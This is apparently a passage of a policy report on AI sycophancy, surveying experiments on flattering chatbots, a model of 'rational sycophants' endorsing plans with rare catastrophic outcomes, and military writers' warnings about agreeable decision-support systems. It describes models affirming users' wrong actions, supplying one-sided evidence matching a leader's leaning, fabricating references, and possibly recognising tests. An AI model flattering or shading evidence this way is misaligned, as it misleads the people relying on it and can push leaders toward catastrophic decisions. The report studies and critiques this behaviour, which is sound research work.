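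**Asking for objections** helps, and any leader can do it, but objections produced on request are selected evidence too. If the model supplies three that look as strong as its three supporting points, a minister who takes everything at face value will drop from 95% confidence back to 70%. That figure is right, but only because two errors cancel out. If the objections are weak, the minister will stay too confident.

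In the number puzzle, people whose chatbot always contradicted them found the rule more often than people with the standard chatbot, but only about half as often as people who saw random examples. So the minister could make a better request by asking for every limited strike on a neighbour's missile sites since 1990 and what followed each one. Unlike a list of only the strikes that went unanswered, which can only support the plan, the full list could count against it.

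Telling a model to look for contrary evidence has had mixed results. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models Wason's task and found that they, too, mostly proposed triples that fitted their own guess. Prompts to consider opposites or counterexamples raised the average share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%. When Xiao and Yu told their models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis, Qwen3-Next became 23 points more accurate, but MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate even though it opened contradicting documents more often. Somebody on the staff should therefore read what the model finds.

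Anyone can run a quicker check. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting several separate conversations, expressing a slight leaning in each, and seeing whether the model's evidence changes to match. An aide could open a new conversation and claim to be fairly sure that the neighbour would retaliate. If the model gives three equally good points for that view, the minister should return to 70%.

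## What agreeable AI does to people's choices

The calculations about selected evidence assume a reader who follows the rules of probability, but real people may ignore a chatbot or notice the one useful warning in a page of encouragement. The experiments relevant to premise 3, the claim that a model's agreement changes what leaders believe and choose, seem to contradict each other. Agreeable chatbots made people more sure of themselves in several experiments, but in the one that covered the widest range of decisions, a sycophantic chatbot brought people who disagreed closer together.

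### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that chatbots affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). They tested 11 models on requests for advice, Reddit posts about personal conflicts, and statements describing harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature. On 2,000 posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the models still affirmed the writer in 51% of cases.

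They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had blamed the person in their position, then read a reply that affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight turns. The agreeable version of the chatbot affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

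People who received affirming replies felt more in the right than those who received critical ones, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. The figures for willingness reflect what people said they would do, but participants also wrote letters to the other person. In these letters, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

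Participants rated the affirming replies as better, trusted their source more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, yet its affirmation swayed them just as much. Being generally wary of AI may therefore do little to protect a minister. Affirmation had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, which is worrying because officials write ministry memos to look objective.

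The main weakness is that affirmation was compared only with criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. In the imagined conflicts, criticism was probably close to candid advice, since the forum had also blamed the person the chatbot criticized. But nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so the critical chatbot may have led some people to blame themselves too much, which could account for part of the 25% difference.

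### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment. One group discussed gun control with the standard GPT-4o, a second with a version instructed to validate their views, and a third with a version instructed to question them. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

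The validating version made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning version did the opposite. The standard models had no effect on attitudes, according to a summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. The results therefore show how a chatbot can affect attitudes when told to flatter, but they are much weaker evidence about the chatbots people ordinarily use.

The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, and others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. The choice of examples also seemed to do more harm than praise did in the number puzzle from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*.

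People also regarded the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If leaders react the same way, a minister who receives one memo for the strike and one against it may trust the wrong one because it agrees with them and therefore seems unbiased. The flattering chatbots raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy compared with the average person's, so the effect may extend beyond the topic of the conversation.

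### A sycophantic chatbot that narrowed disagreements

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann, provides the main evidence against premise 3. In March 2026, they paid about 1,500 American adults to complete ten decision tasks each from a set of 30. They took the tasks from an existing collection, so they couldn't choose ones that suited a hypothesis. Some had correct answers, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on taste or values, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and prices.

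Participants read about a task and said which way they were leaning. For some tasks, they then decided without advice. For others, they first chatted for about three minutes with either a standard chatbot or one told to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The standard chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. If it had led people further toward what they already favoured, those with opposite leanings should have ended up further apart.

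The standard chatbot brought the two groups' choices closer together. Without AI, their average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices on a task normally vary). The chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and each group moved toward the other by a similar amount. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten of those results were at least marginally significant. The gap seemed to grow in one task, which asked how much people would pay for coffee. Participants also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on the tasks with correct answers.

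Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot. Most (82.3%) predicted that it would push the two groups further apart, and only 10% predicted convergence as strong as the experiment found. The researchers had just answered a question about how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have made them more pessimistic.

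More sycophancy eliminated almost all the convergence. The flattering chatbot supported the user in 77% of its arguments, up from 62% for the standard one, and the two groups ended up about as far apart as they would have been without a chatbot. People lost the benefit of advice, but they didn't become more extreme than they would have been alone.

The standard chatbot also made participants more confident that they had chosen well. Some of that confidence was justified on tasks with correct answers, because their accuracy rose too, but there was no way to check it on matters of taste or value. Participants did not become measurably surer that their initial leaning was right, so the effect differed from the false certainty in the number puzzle. Still, a minister who feels surer of a decision may be slower to reverse it, even if the decision was a little more moderate.

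To check whether these results came from an unusually mild chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages for all 30 tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, which further supports premise 1. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the standard chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the flattering version. Sycophancy on this measure has shown no significant trend since 2024.

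The comparison suggests that the experiment is a fair guide to the advice people now get on tasks like these, but customised software could be worse. A short addition to the chatbot's instructions made it more sycophantic than any of the 102 models, and a contractor who wants officials to enjoy a new system could easily write something similar.

### Whether people discount flattery

It is puzzling that a one-sided adviser brought people's positions closer together. In the conversations, arguments for and against a person's leaning seemed to carry about equal weight, so hearing more supporting arguments should have pushed people further toward that leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect chatbots to flatter them and adjust for it.

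Users can correct for a model's flattery when it is about as strong as they expect. Suppose a minister has learned that the ministry's model usually adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of success of any plan the minister likes. If the model's unbiased estimate for a strike is 50%, it reports 65%, and the minister subtracts 15 to get back to 50%. If an update makes the model add 35 points and the minister doesn't notice the change, the model reports 85% and the minister settles on 70%.

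This fits the weaker convergence with the flattering chatbot, which was more flattering than users were accustomed to. It also fits the finding that participants who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less, since experience may teach people how much to discount. If so, a minister who rarely uses a chatbot is at greater risk than the aides who use one every day.

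Other evidence counts against this explanation. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased, and those in Cheng and colleagues' often called theirs "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. People who think an adviser is objective have no reason to discount its advice. They might be discounting it without realizing, or the standard chatbot may have given people useful information about unfamiliar problems. Convergence was stronger in conversations where the chatbot gave more objective facts, and on tasks with correct answers it was stronger when the chatbot gave a number close to the right one.

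Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether people converged because chatting gave them more time to think, or because compliments made criticism easier to accept, and found no sign of either. All these checks rely on correlations within the experiment, so they can't show which explanation is right.

Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the affirming replies, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's found the flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first group compared approval with criticism, while the second compared a lot of approval with even more. People may like roughly the amount of agreement that companies already provide.

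### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment on people much closer to the leaders this report is about. Nearly 300 managers and executives saw a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and forecast what the price would be a month later. Some then discussed the question in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT and did not talk to colleagues. Everyone then made a second forecast.

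*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) compares executives who used ChatGPT with executives who talked to colleagues. The two groups started with similar expectations, but the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' second forecasts proved more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

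The accuracy result is weaker than it looks because everyone forecast the same share on the same date. If Nvidia had soared that month, the ChatGPT users' optimistic forecasts would have looked accurate. Their version of ChatGPT also had no live market data.

The experiment also doesn't show that sycophancy caused the result. ChatGPT may have extended the rising line on the chart regardless of who was asking. To detect sycophancy, the researchers would have had to check whether ChatGPT made optimists more optimistic and pessimists more pessimistic, but the published summaries report only averages. One of the researchers' suggested explanations is still relevant to premise 3. People in the discussion groups may have moderated their forecasts because they heard other views and didn't want to look naive, a pressure that an executive alone with a chatbot didn't face.

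### No advice, human advice or candid advice

Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears once they are sorted by what each one compared.

| Study | What people used | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Standard chatbot | No advice | Opposing groups moved closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Chatbot told to build confidence | No advice | No detectable change |
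| Rathje and colleagues | Standard chatbot | Chat about pets | No effect on political attitudes |
| Rathje and colleagues | Chatbot told to validate | Chat about pets | More extreme and more certain |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | ChatGPT | Talking to colleagues | More optimistic, less accurate |
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming replies | Critical replies | Surer of being right, less willing to apologise |
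| *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* | Standard chatbot | Random examples | More confident, fewer correct answers |

In these studies, an ordinary sycophantic chatbot does little harm compared with no advice, and sometimes helps. It is worse than advice from colleagues or from an AI that doesn't favour the user, although the evidence about colleagues comes from a single share price.

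For ordinary people, the evidence mostly supports premise 3, which concerns the comparison with candid advice. Even Conlon and Schwardmann's results support it, since making their chatbot more sycophantic kept people closer to their first leaning. They didn't test a candid chatbot, but their data allow a rough guess at its effect. Across tasks and chatbots, each extra percentage point in the share of supporting arguments was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less convergence. If that held down to an even split, a balanced chatbot would have narrowed the gap by about 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.22. This is an extrapolation from a correlation, and a balanced answer isn't always a candid one, because sometimes most of the good arguments are on one side.

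A flattering model can be better than no model and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a strike has a 40% chance of success. The minister believes the chance is 80% and will order the strike if the chance seems to be above 60%. A sceptical colleague puts it at 10%.

| Advice | Minister's estimate | Colleague's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Flattering model | 65% | 20% | 45 points |
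| Candid model | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

The flattering model provides information that neither official had considered, so it improves both estimates even though it shades each one toward what the reader already thought. An experiment that measured only the gap between the estimates and the truth would show a clear benefit, even though the minister still orders a strike that candid advice would have prevented.

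The effect of an agreeable model on a government depends a great deal on whose advice it replaces. If an hour with the general staff would have brought the minister down to 55%, and the minister consults the model instead, the model has caused the strike. If the minister would otherwise have asked nobody, the model has done no harm and has slightly improved the minister's judgment.

### Soldiers, cadets and police officers

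Several experiments have tested how military personnel respond to AI advice. They mostly look for automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much, and its opposite, algorithm aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a realistic copy of an AI system for choosing military targets. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The aversion was weaker when the system explained its recommendations.

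*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received a recommendation attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the other participants. They were nearly twice as likely to change when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told testing was still under way, but this information made almost no difference to the other participants.

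In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Defense One (2026) reported that cadets were less than half as likely to make that mistake. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also already better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to take advice.

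These results suggest that soldiers don't simply do what an AI recommends, but they are weaker evidence against premise 3 than they seem. In both studies the danger was that the AI would lead people to abandon a correct judgment, whereas a sycophantic AI agrees with the judgment they already hold. If the system had always agreed with the cadets' first answer, Kahn and colleagues would have recorded no automation bias, because no cadet would have had a reason to switch, and the cadets' mistakes would have gone uncorrected.

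In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Selten and colleagues point out that officers can therefore catch a faulty recommendation, but a fair system may fail to correct a biased officer.

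If other officials behave the same way, they will resist sycophantic advice less than any other kind. But that doesn't show that the advice changes what they do. An officer who follows a recommendation to patrol the street they had already chosen might have gone there anyway. And if officials ignore advice that contradicts them, a candid model might not have changed their minds either, in which case a sycophantic model does little additional damage. For leaders, this is probably a more serious objection to premise 3 than the convergence result.

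### From paid volunteers to leaders

None of these experiments compared the decisions officials or executives make when using a sycophantic model with those they make when using a candid one. The studies that did vary sycophancy used volunteers from the general public. Some of the differences between these volunteers and a minister could make the minister more susceptible to sycophancy, while others could make the minister less so.

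The volunteers had little invested in their answers. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, people said which answer they leaned towards on a problem they had just read about, often with a bonus of around $3 at stake, so a few facts could easily change their minds. A minister may have argued for a policy for years and would look weak abandoning it. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to a person's identity, as political questions often are. The decision to attack a neighbouring country has more in common with Rathje and colleagues' political topics than with pricing two bags of coffee.

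Cheng and colleagues' experiments may exaggerate the effect on leaders. Cheng, Lee and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately chose ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts for the live chats, partly because people's beliefs about those are easier to change. The effects were also smaller when participants discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's. This may be because people are harder to influence when they know the situation well, but the two kinds of experiment also differed in other ways.

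The conversations were also short, lasting three minutes or eight turns, whereas a model used daily for months can learn what its user thinks. Penn State reported that in a study where 38 people used the same chatbot for two weeks, models mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views accurately. Over long use, a minister might learn how much to discount the model's agreement, or might come to rely on it. Calacci, one of the researchers, said that nobody yet knows the risks or benefits of extended conversations with models that share a person's views.

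High stakes give a leader more reason to check advice, and the Israeli soldiers did become more sceptical when more civilians were at risk. But the soldiers were reacting to a machine's recommendation. Ministers reading a memo that supports their own plan may not see it as a recommendation to be sceptical about.

A minority of the 1,500 people could also have become more extreme even though the average shift was a convergence of 0.22 standard deviations, and a few badly misled leaders could be enough to cause a catastrophe. An agreeable model would matter most to leaders who are still undecided. Suppose a minister is 65% sure that a strike will succeed, and candid advice would lower that to 50%. The minister might call off the strike after hearing that advice, but not if the model agrees that the plan is sound. A minister whose confidence would fall only from 95% to 85% will order the strike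 whichever model the ministry uses.

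## Why a confirmed plan could end in catastrophe

Most bad advice does limited damage, but bad advice about a plan that usually works and occasionally ends in disaster is much more dangerous. The possible disaster is easy to leave out of a memo, and each success makes the plan look safer than it is.

Axelrod and Page analyse advice about such plans in *Rational sycophants and catastrophic risks* (*PNAS*, 2026). A "rational sycophant" is a human adviser who supports a plan while expecting it to do harm, even though the leader rewards good advice as strongly as they punish bad advice. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026), Page had doubted that anyone could have a rational motive for this beyond pleasing the boss, and was surprised to find one in the paper's model.

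### A strike that usually works

This happens only if most of the plan's possible outcomes are good, so that its median is positive, and the rare bad ones are severe enough to make its average negative. Suppose the strike on the missile depot goes unanswered 90% of the time and makes the country slightly safer, a gain of 1. In the other 10% of cases, the neighbour's ally joins the fighting and the country loses 20.

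| Outcome | Probability | Effect on the country | Effect on an adviser who endorsed the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retaliation | 90% | +1 | +1 |
| Wider war | 10% | −20 | −1 |
| Average | | −1.1 | +0.8 |

The median outcome is a gain of 1, but the average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the country should not strike. The adviser gets +1 for endorsing a plan that works and −1 for endorsing one that fails, so endorsing this one earns 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 on average. If the minister goes ahead anyway, an adviser who objected will look wrong nine times out of ten.

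The adviser's interests differ from the country's because the adviser's penalty is the same for a war as for a minor setback. With these payoffs, the strike is worth the risk only if the chance of a wider war is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, but the adviser gains on average by endorsing any plan that fails less than half the time. A penalty of 20 would remove the conflict, but a leader can't make dismissal 20 times as severe.

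Small errors also matter far more for a plan like this. Suppose a sycophantic memo puts the chance of a wider war at 4% when it is really 10%. The strike's expected value would appear to be +0.16 instead of −1.1, giving the minister a reason to order it. If the worst outcome were a loss of 1, the same error would change the expected value by only 0.12. Few readers could tell from a memo whether the chance was 4% or 10%. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) gives a more extreme example, in which small errors in a risk model turn a chance of one in a million into one in 50.

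### Why a good record says little

A short run of successes is weak evidence that a minister's adviser is wise. Suppose a wise adviser endorses only plans that fail 2% of the time, and a reckless one endorses plans like the strike, which fail 10% of the time. The wise adviser has a 90% chance of five successes in a row (0.98⁵), and the reckless one has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). If the minister starts out thinking either kind is equally likely, five straight successes raise the probability that the adviser is wise from 50% to only about 60%.

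The minister would need to see 35 successes in a row to be 95% sure that the adviser isn't reckless. Few leaders order that many military strikes, and a reckless adviser would have a 97% chance of causing at least one disaster in 35 strikes. A single failure is more informative, since it raises the probability that the adviser is reckless from 50% to 83%, but by then the country is at war.

Real plans have more than two possible outcomes, which makes judging advisers harder still. In long-tailed distributions, where most outcomes are ordinary and a few are extreme, the largest loss can be about as big as everything else combined. An average taken before that loss is badly misleading. Axelrod and Page conclude that rational sycophants may therefore gain influence. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* summarises research suggesting that people weigh advice partly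 by the adviser's past accuracy and confidence. A reckless adviser who has been lucky so far can do well on both.

The study's historical examples include the Vietnam War, General Motors' decision to keep a flawed ignition switch, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Axelrod also thinks sycophancy probably contributed to the Russian president's optimism about attacking Ukraine and the American president's optimism about attacking Iran. The model shows that supporting such decisions could have been rational for the advisers, but not that any of them reasoned this way.

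### From human advisers to AI models

The model describes people, so applying it to AI is an inference. In RLHF, raters usually score an answer soon after reading it. A rater who approves the minister's memo doesn't yet know whether the strike will start a war, so the rare disaster doesn't affect the score.

Waiting for the outcome before rewarding the model would help less than it seems. Suppose a developer gave the model +1 when a plan it endorsed worked and −1 when one failed. Endorsing the strike would earn +0.8 on average, just as it did for the human adviser, and training would make the model more likely to endorse similar plans. The developer could fix this by making the penalty proportional to the harm. The developer could also pool results from thousands of users, which would reveal a 10% failure rate that no single minister could detect. That might work for business plans, but there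 are few wars to learn from, and their results can take years to become clear.

The analogy fails in other ways. A model has no career to protect, and premise 5 assumes that it isn't knowingly recommending something harmful. A rational human sycophant would encourage even a hesitant minister to strike, because the strike usually works, and would oppose a plan that usually fails. A sycophantic model supports whatever the minister already favours, so it is less dangerous than the human adviser when the minister is cautious, but it may also endorse plans that will probably fail.

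Models are also far easier to test. A developer can write 5,000 hypothetical war plans with known odds and have a model assess them all, which would be impractical with a general. Half the prompts could say that the minister favours the plan and half that the minister opposes it. A candid model would reject plans with a negative average outcome regardless of the minister's view.

Such a test would be most useful if the prompts didn't state the odds. A model that multiplies correctly when told there is a 10% chance of a wider war might still fail to mention the neighbour's ally unless asked. Even a good score wouldn't prove that the model raises such risks in real use, since it may recognise the test. But ministers have no comparable test for their human advisers.

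### Leaders have always had flatterers

Leaders listened to yes-men long before AI, so it isn't obvious that a sycophantic model adds any danger. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how an ordinary attempt to make employees work hard can lead to flattery. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, gives the example of a boss who has a rough estimate of some number, such as the best value for a design parameter, and pays an employee to produce a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close it comes to the boss's estimate. The employee then has a reason to find out what the boss thinks and report something similar.

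Raters who train AI models are sometimes in the same position as this boss. When they don't know whether an answer is right, they can only compare it with what they already believe, so training rewards the model for matching their beliefs.

In this theory, a sensible boss would hide their opinion until the employee had reported. *Why Yes Men* objects that real bosses of yes-men usually make their views plain. It suggests that they do this to display dominance or to impress superiors who will judge them by how closely their staff agree with them. If so, some leaders may not want a candid model even if they could have one.

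Research on chief executives provides some of the best evidence that flattery affects real leaders. In *Set up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern surveyed 451 chief executives of US public companies, along with managers and directors who dealt with them. Over a year, the average manager or director gave the chief executive a slightly exaggerated compliment about a strategic issue 3.6 times and overstated their agreement 3.3 times. Chief executives of higher social status received more of both, especially from people of lower status.

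Executives who were flattered more tended to rate their own judgment and leadership further above their peers' ratings of them. Those with the most inflated views of themselves were also less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. Both direct correlations were modest, at about 0.25, and a survey can't rule out every other explanation. Still, the survey covered executives running large companies, while most experiments on AI sycophancy use paid volunteers.

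In *Flattery's Dark Side* (2012), Stern stressed that overconfident executives hurt company performance by failing to change course when results were poor, and that overconfidence did not lower performance by itself. Similarly, a sycophantic model could do as much damage by encouraging a minister to continue a failing war as by encouraging the minister to start it. Company boards can limit such damage by replacing a failing executive. In *Warning to CEOs* (2012), Boyer reported that heavy flattery combined with long underperformance could raise the likelihood of dismissal by as much as 64%. A government could also replace a minister, but doing so would not undo the war.

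Human flattery has contributed to catastrophes far worse than a failed company. A reader discussing the online essay *Before LLM Psychosis, There Was Yes-Man Psychosis* cites China's famine of 1959–61, which killed between 15 and 55 million people. Local officials reported impossible harvests because bad news was politically dangerous, and the state seized grain as though the harvests were real. The famine makes it more plausible that agreeing with leaders can lead to disaster, but it also weakens the case that AI is needed to cause one.

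### What a model adds to human flattery

A model can flatter a leader in private. When an aide praises a minister's plan in a meeting, a colleague can object, and others may notice that the minister promotes people who agree. But nobody else hears the minister's conversation with a chatbot, so nobody else knows that the chatbot's praise needs correcting.

A model is also always available. At the rates Park and colleagues found, a chief executive with 20 such colleagues would hear about 140 exaggerated compliments or agreements a year. A leader who consulted a model ten times a day and received one sycophantic answer in ten would reach that number in less than five months. A human flatterer may also offer little beyond "great judgment", whereas a model can write several pages of accurate supporting arguments on request. In the experiments on political opinions, one-sided facts changed attitudes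 more than validation did.

The most important difference between a model and a subordinate may be that the model appears neutral. TechTarget, a technology trade publication, notes that senior executives already hear little disagreement. The executive's framing still sways a model, even though it seems to remove that problem because it isn't competing for a promotion. Stern advises chief executives to consult people who don't depend on them for a job. A model seems to meet that standard while still telling the leader what they want to hear.

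The Chinese famine may be a human parallel. According to a summary posted in the same online discussion, Mao Zedong doubted the reported harvests until he heard that Qian Xuesen, China's most respected scientist, had calculated from the energy in sunlight that enormous yields were theoretically possible. Qian estimated at least 80 times a normal yield. An AI wrote the summary, so its claim about what persuaded Mao may be wrong. If it is right, Mao saw through ordinary flattery but was misled by what looked like independent analysis.

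Models have advantages over yes-men too. An aide who criticises the minister's favourite plan may lose their job, but the minister can ask a model for criticism without putting anyone at risk. The model may also know things the aides don't. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, even a sycophantic chatbot narrowed disagreements, and participants didn't choose AI advice more often for the tasks where it was more polarising.

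That last result matters because leaders often choose their yes-men. *Before LLM Psychosis, There Was Yes-Man Psychosis* argues that over the years leaders keep the people who agree with them and let the others go. If they don't choose models in the same way, a model could be their least flattering adviser. It is unclear whether findings about ordinary volunteers apply to someone who has spent a decade removing dissenters.

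Readers of the essay also disagreed about how far flattery can take a leader from reality. One argued that profits, growth and market share keep a chief executive grounded. Another replied that dictators can make the world around them fit their beliefs. Neither point is very reassuring about rare disasters, because a company or country taking a 10% risk of ruin can report excellent, accurate figures until the year it goes wrong.

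### How leaders can judge their advisers

Axelrod and Page recommend that leaders stop rewarding and punishing advisers for outcomes and instead judge the depth and coherence of their reasoning. They acknowledge this is difficult because leaders can't help rewarding advice that turned out well. They also suggest formal procedures that require leaders to consider worst cases, and a culture in which advisers are inclined to be honest.

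*The Skin In The Game Heuristic* recommends almost the opposite, that people bear the consequences of the risks they create. People shielded from harm have an incentive to hide risks in rare outcomes, which delays the disaster. A bad driver, by contrast, is exposed to the dangers he creates on the road, and so eventually stops endangering others.

This works well when there are many small failures and the people responsible suffer in proportion, but badly when the first failure is a major war, since removing the adviser afterwards protects nobody. For decisions like the strike, it is better to judge the reasoning beforehand.

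Depth and coherence are poor tests of an AI model. A leader who judges advisers by the quality of their arguments may rank a fluent, sycophantic model above an honest analyst who writes badly. Requiring a worst case is more useful because it shows whether the memo has left something out. For the strike, the minister would need to know what the worst plausible outcome is, how bad it would be compared with the expected gain, and why anyone believes its probability is below 1 in 21. It may be impossible to estimate that probability precisely, but an adviser who can't defend a figure below that threshold has not made the case for striking.

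The minister should collect these estimates before revealing a preference, so that neither people nor models can copy it. The advisers should also include some outsiders. In the survey of chief executives, those who more often sought strategic advice from people who weren't their friends, or who had different professional backgrounds, changed strategy more. That doesn't prove that the advice caused the changes, but asking outsiders takes little effort.

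### The people who could still stop the plan

A sycophantic model that convinces a minister can cause a catastrophe only if colleagues and institutions also fail to stop the plan. Suppose sycophantic advice gives each of five ministers a 20% chance of wrongly favouring a strike, and the strike needs a majority. If the ministers judge independently, the chance that at least three wrongly favour it is only about 6%. If they all rely on the same misleading staff paper, that chance could rise to nearly 20%, because they would tend to be wrong together.

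A catastrophic decision is more likely when any one of several leaders can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that such groups act more often than they should, even if every member wants what is best for everyone. If five governments could each start the same war and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance that at least one would do so is 41%. Advice that doubled each government's risk to 20% would raise this to 67%.

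Political oversight may not reliably catch rare dangers either. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), which concerns scientific experiments that could go catastrophically wrong, argues that people tend to feel falsely safe from unlikely events, and that politicians have little incentive to consider harms that may appear only long after anyone could hold them responsible. The incentive problem is smaller for a military strike, because retaliation could begin within hours, while the people who approved the strike are still in office.

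## Military and government decisions

Armed forces already use language models to summarise intelligence and draft plans. On 1 May 2026, the US Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy frontier AI on its classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). One stated purpose is to "augment warfighter decision-making". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that gives commanders a ranked list of possible actions. Military writers have argued at length about how agreeable software will affect commanders, but there has been little measurement of these effects.

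### Warnings from military writers

*Digital Yes-Men*, by the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik, predicts that an agreeable system will worsen a commander's existing biases in the short term. It also predicts that the whole organisation will come to trust the system too much in the long term, presumably because officers who keep hearing that they are right have little reason to check. The Asser Institute (2025), where Kwik works, gives the example of a system that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing.

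Kwik doubts that developers can ever remove sycophancy completely, so he also wants militaries to train users, for example to avoid wording that invites agreement. He also wants them to have procedures for limiting the damage when a model is still sycophantic. *Ask Don't Tell* supports the advice about wording, since it found that questions led to much less sycophancy than assertions did. The two harms are theoretical predictions.

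According to Liu, the PLA Daily article of June 2026 went further, calling sycophancy a "severe threat" and predicting heavier losses and more collateral damage. Liu's report mentions no case or experiment behind these predictions. But the newspaper was worried about China's own forces, so its warning was more than criticism of a rival. In *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI* (2026), a Chinese defence ministry spokesman objected to AI having too much influence on decisions about war. His objection was closer to criticism of a rival, since he was answering a reporter's question about American operations in Venezuela and Iran.

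The PLA Daily has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, though Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep this promise. Even if it does, leaving the decision to a human offers little protection against sycophancy, because a sycophantic model causes harm by influencing the human who decides.

*Bullshit & Botshit*, an essay by a Royal Navy doctor in Wavell Room, compares agreeable AI to deferential staff. A staff officer who senses which plan the commander prefers may unintentionally stress the evidence for it. The essay cites the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq War, which found that officials had presented judgements "with a certainty that was not justified" and that nobody had challenged those judgements. Small Wars Journal (2026) also uses Iraq to illustrate confirmation bias, though the decision to invade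 came two decades before ChatGPT.

The Wavell Room essay includes only one test, in which its author asked a chatbot for academic papers on AI, confirmation bias and leadership. Every reference the chatbot gave was spurious. Fabricating references is a serious fault, but it is different from telling a commander what he wants to hear.

A brief on AI and military decision advantage from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes three ways AI failures could escalate a crisis. An offensive system could malfunction and accidentally start a fight, a badly trained or insecure system could give leaders false information, or leaders could discover that an enemy has compromised their systems and attack before losing the use of them. Sycophancy fits best in the second category, although a sycophantic model can be secure and otherwise well trained. The brief's summary doesn't mention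 sycophancy, but it does recommend leaving humans to interpret an adversary's intent. That would include judging whether a neighbour would retaliate for a strike on its missile depot.

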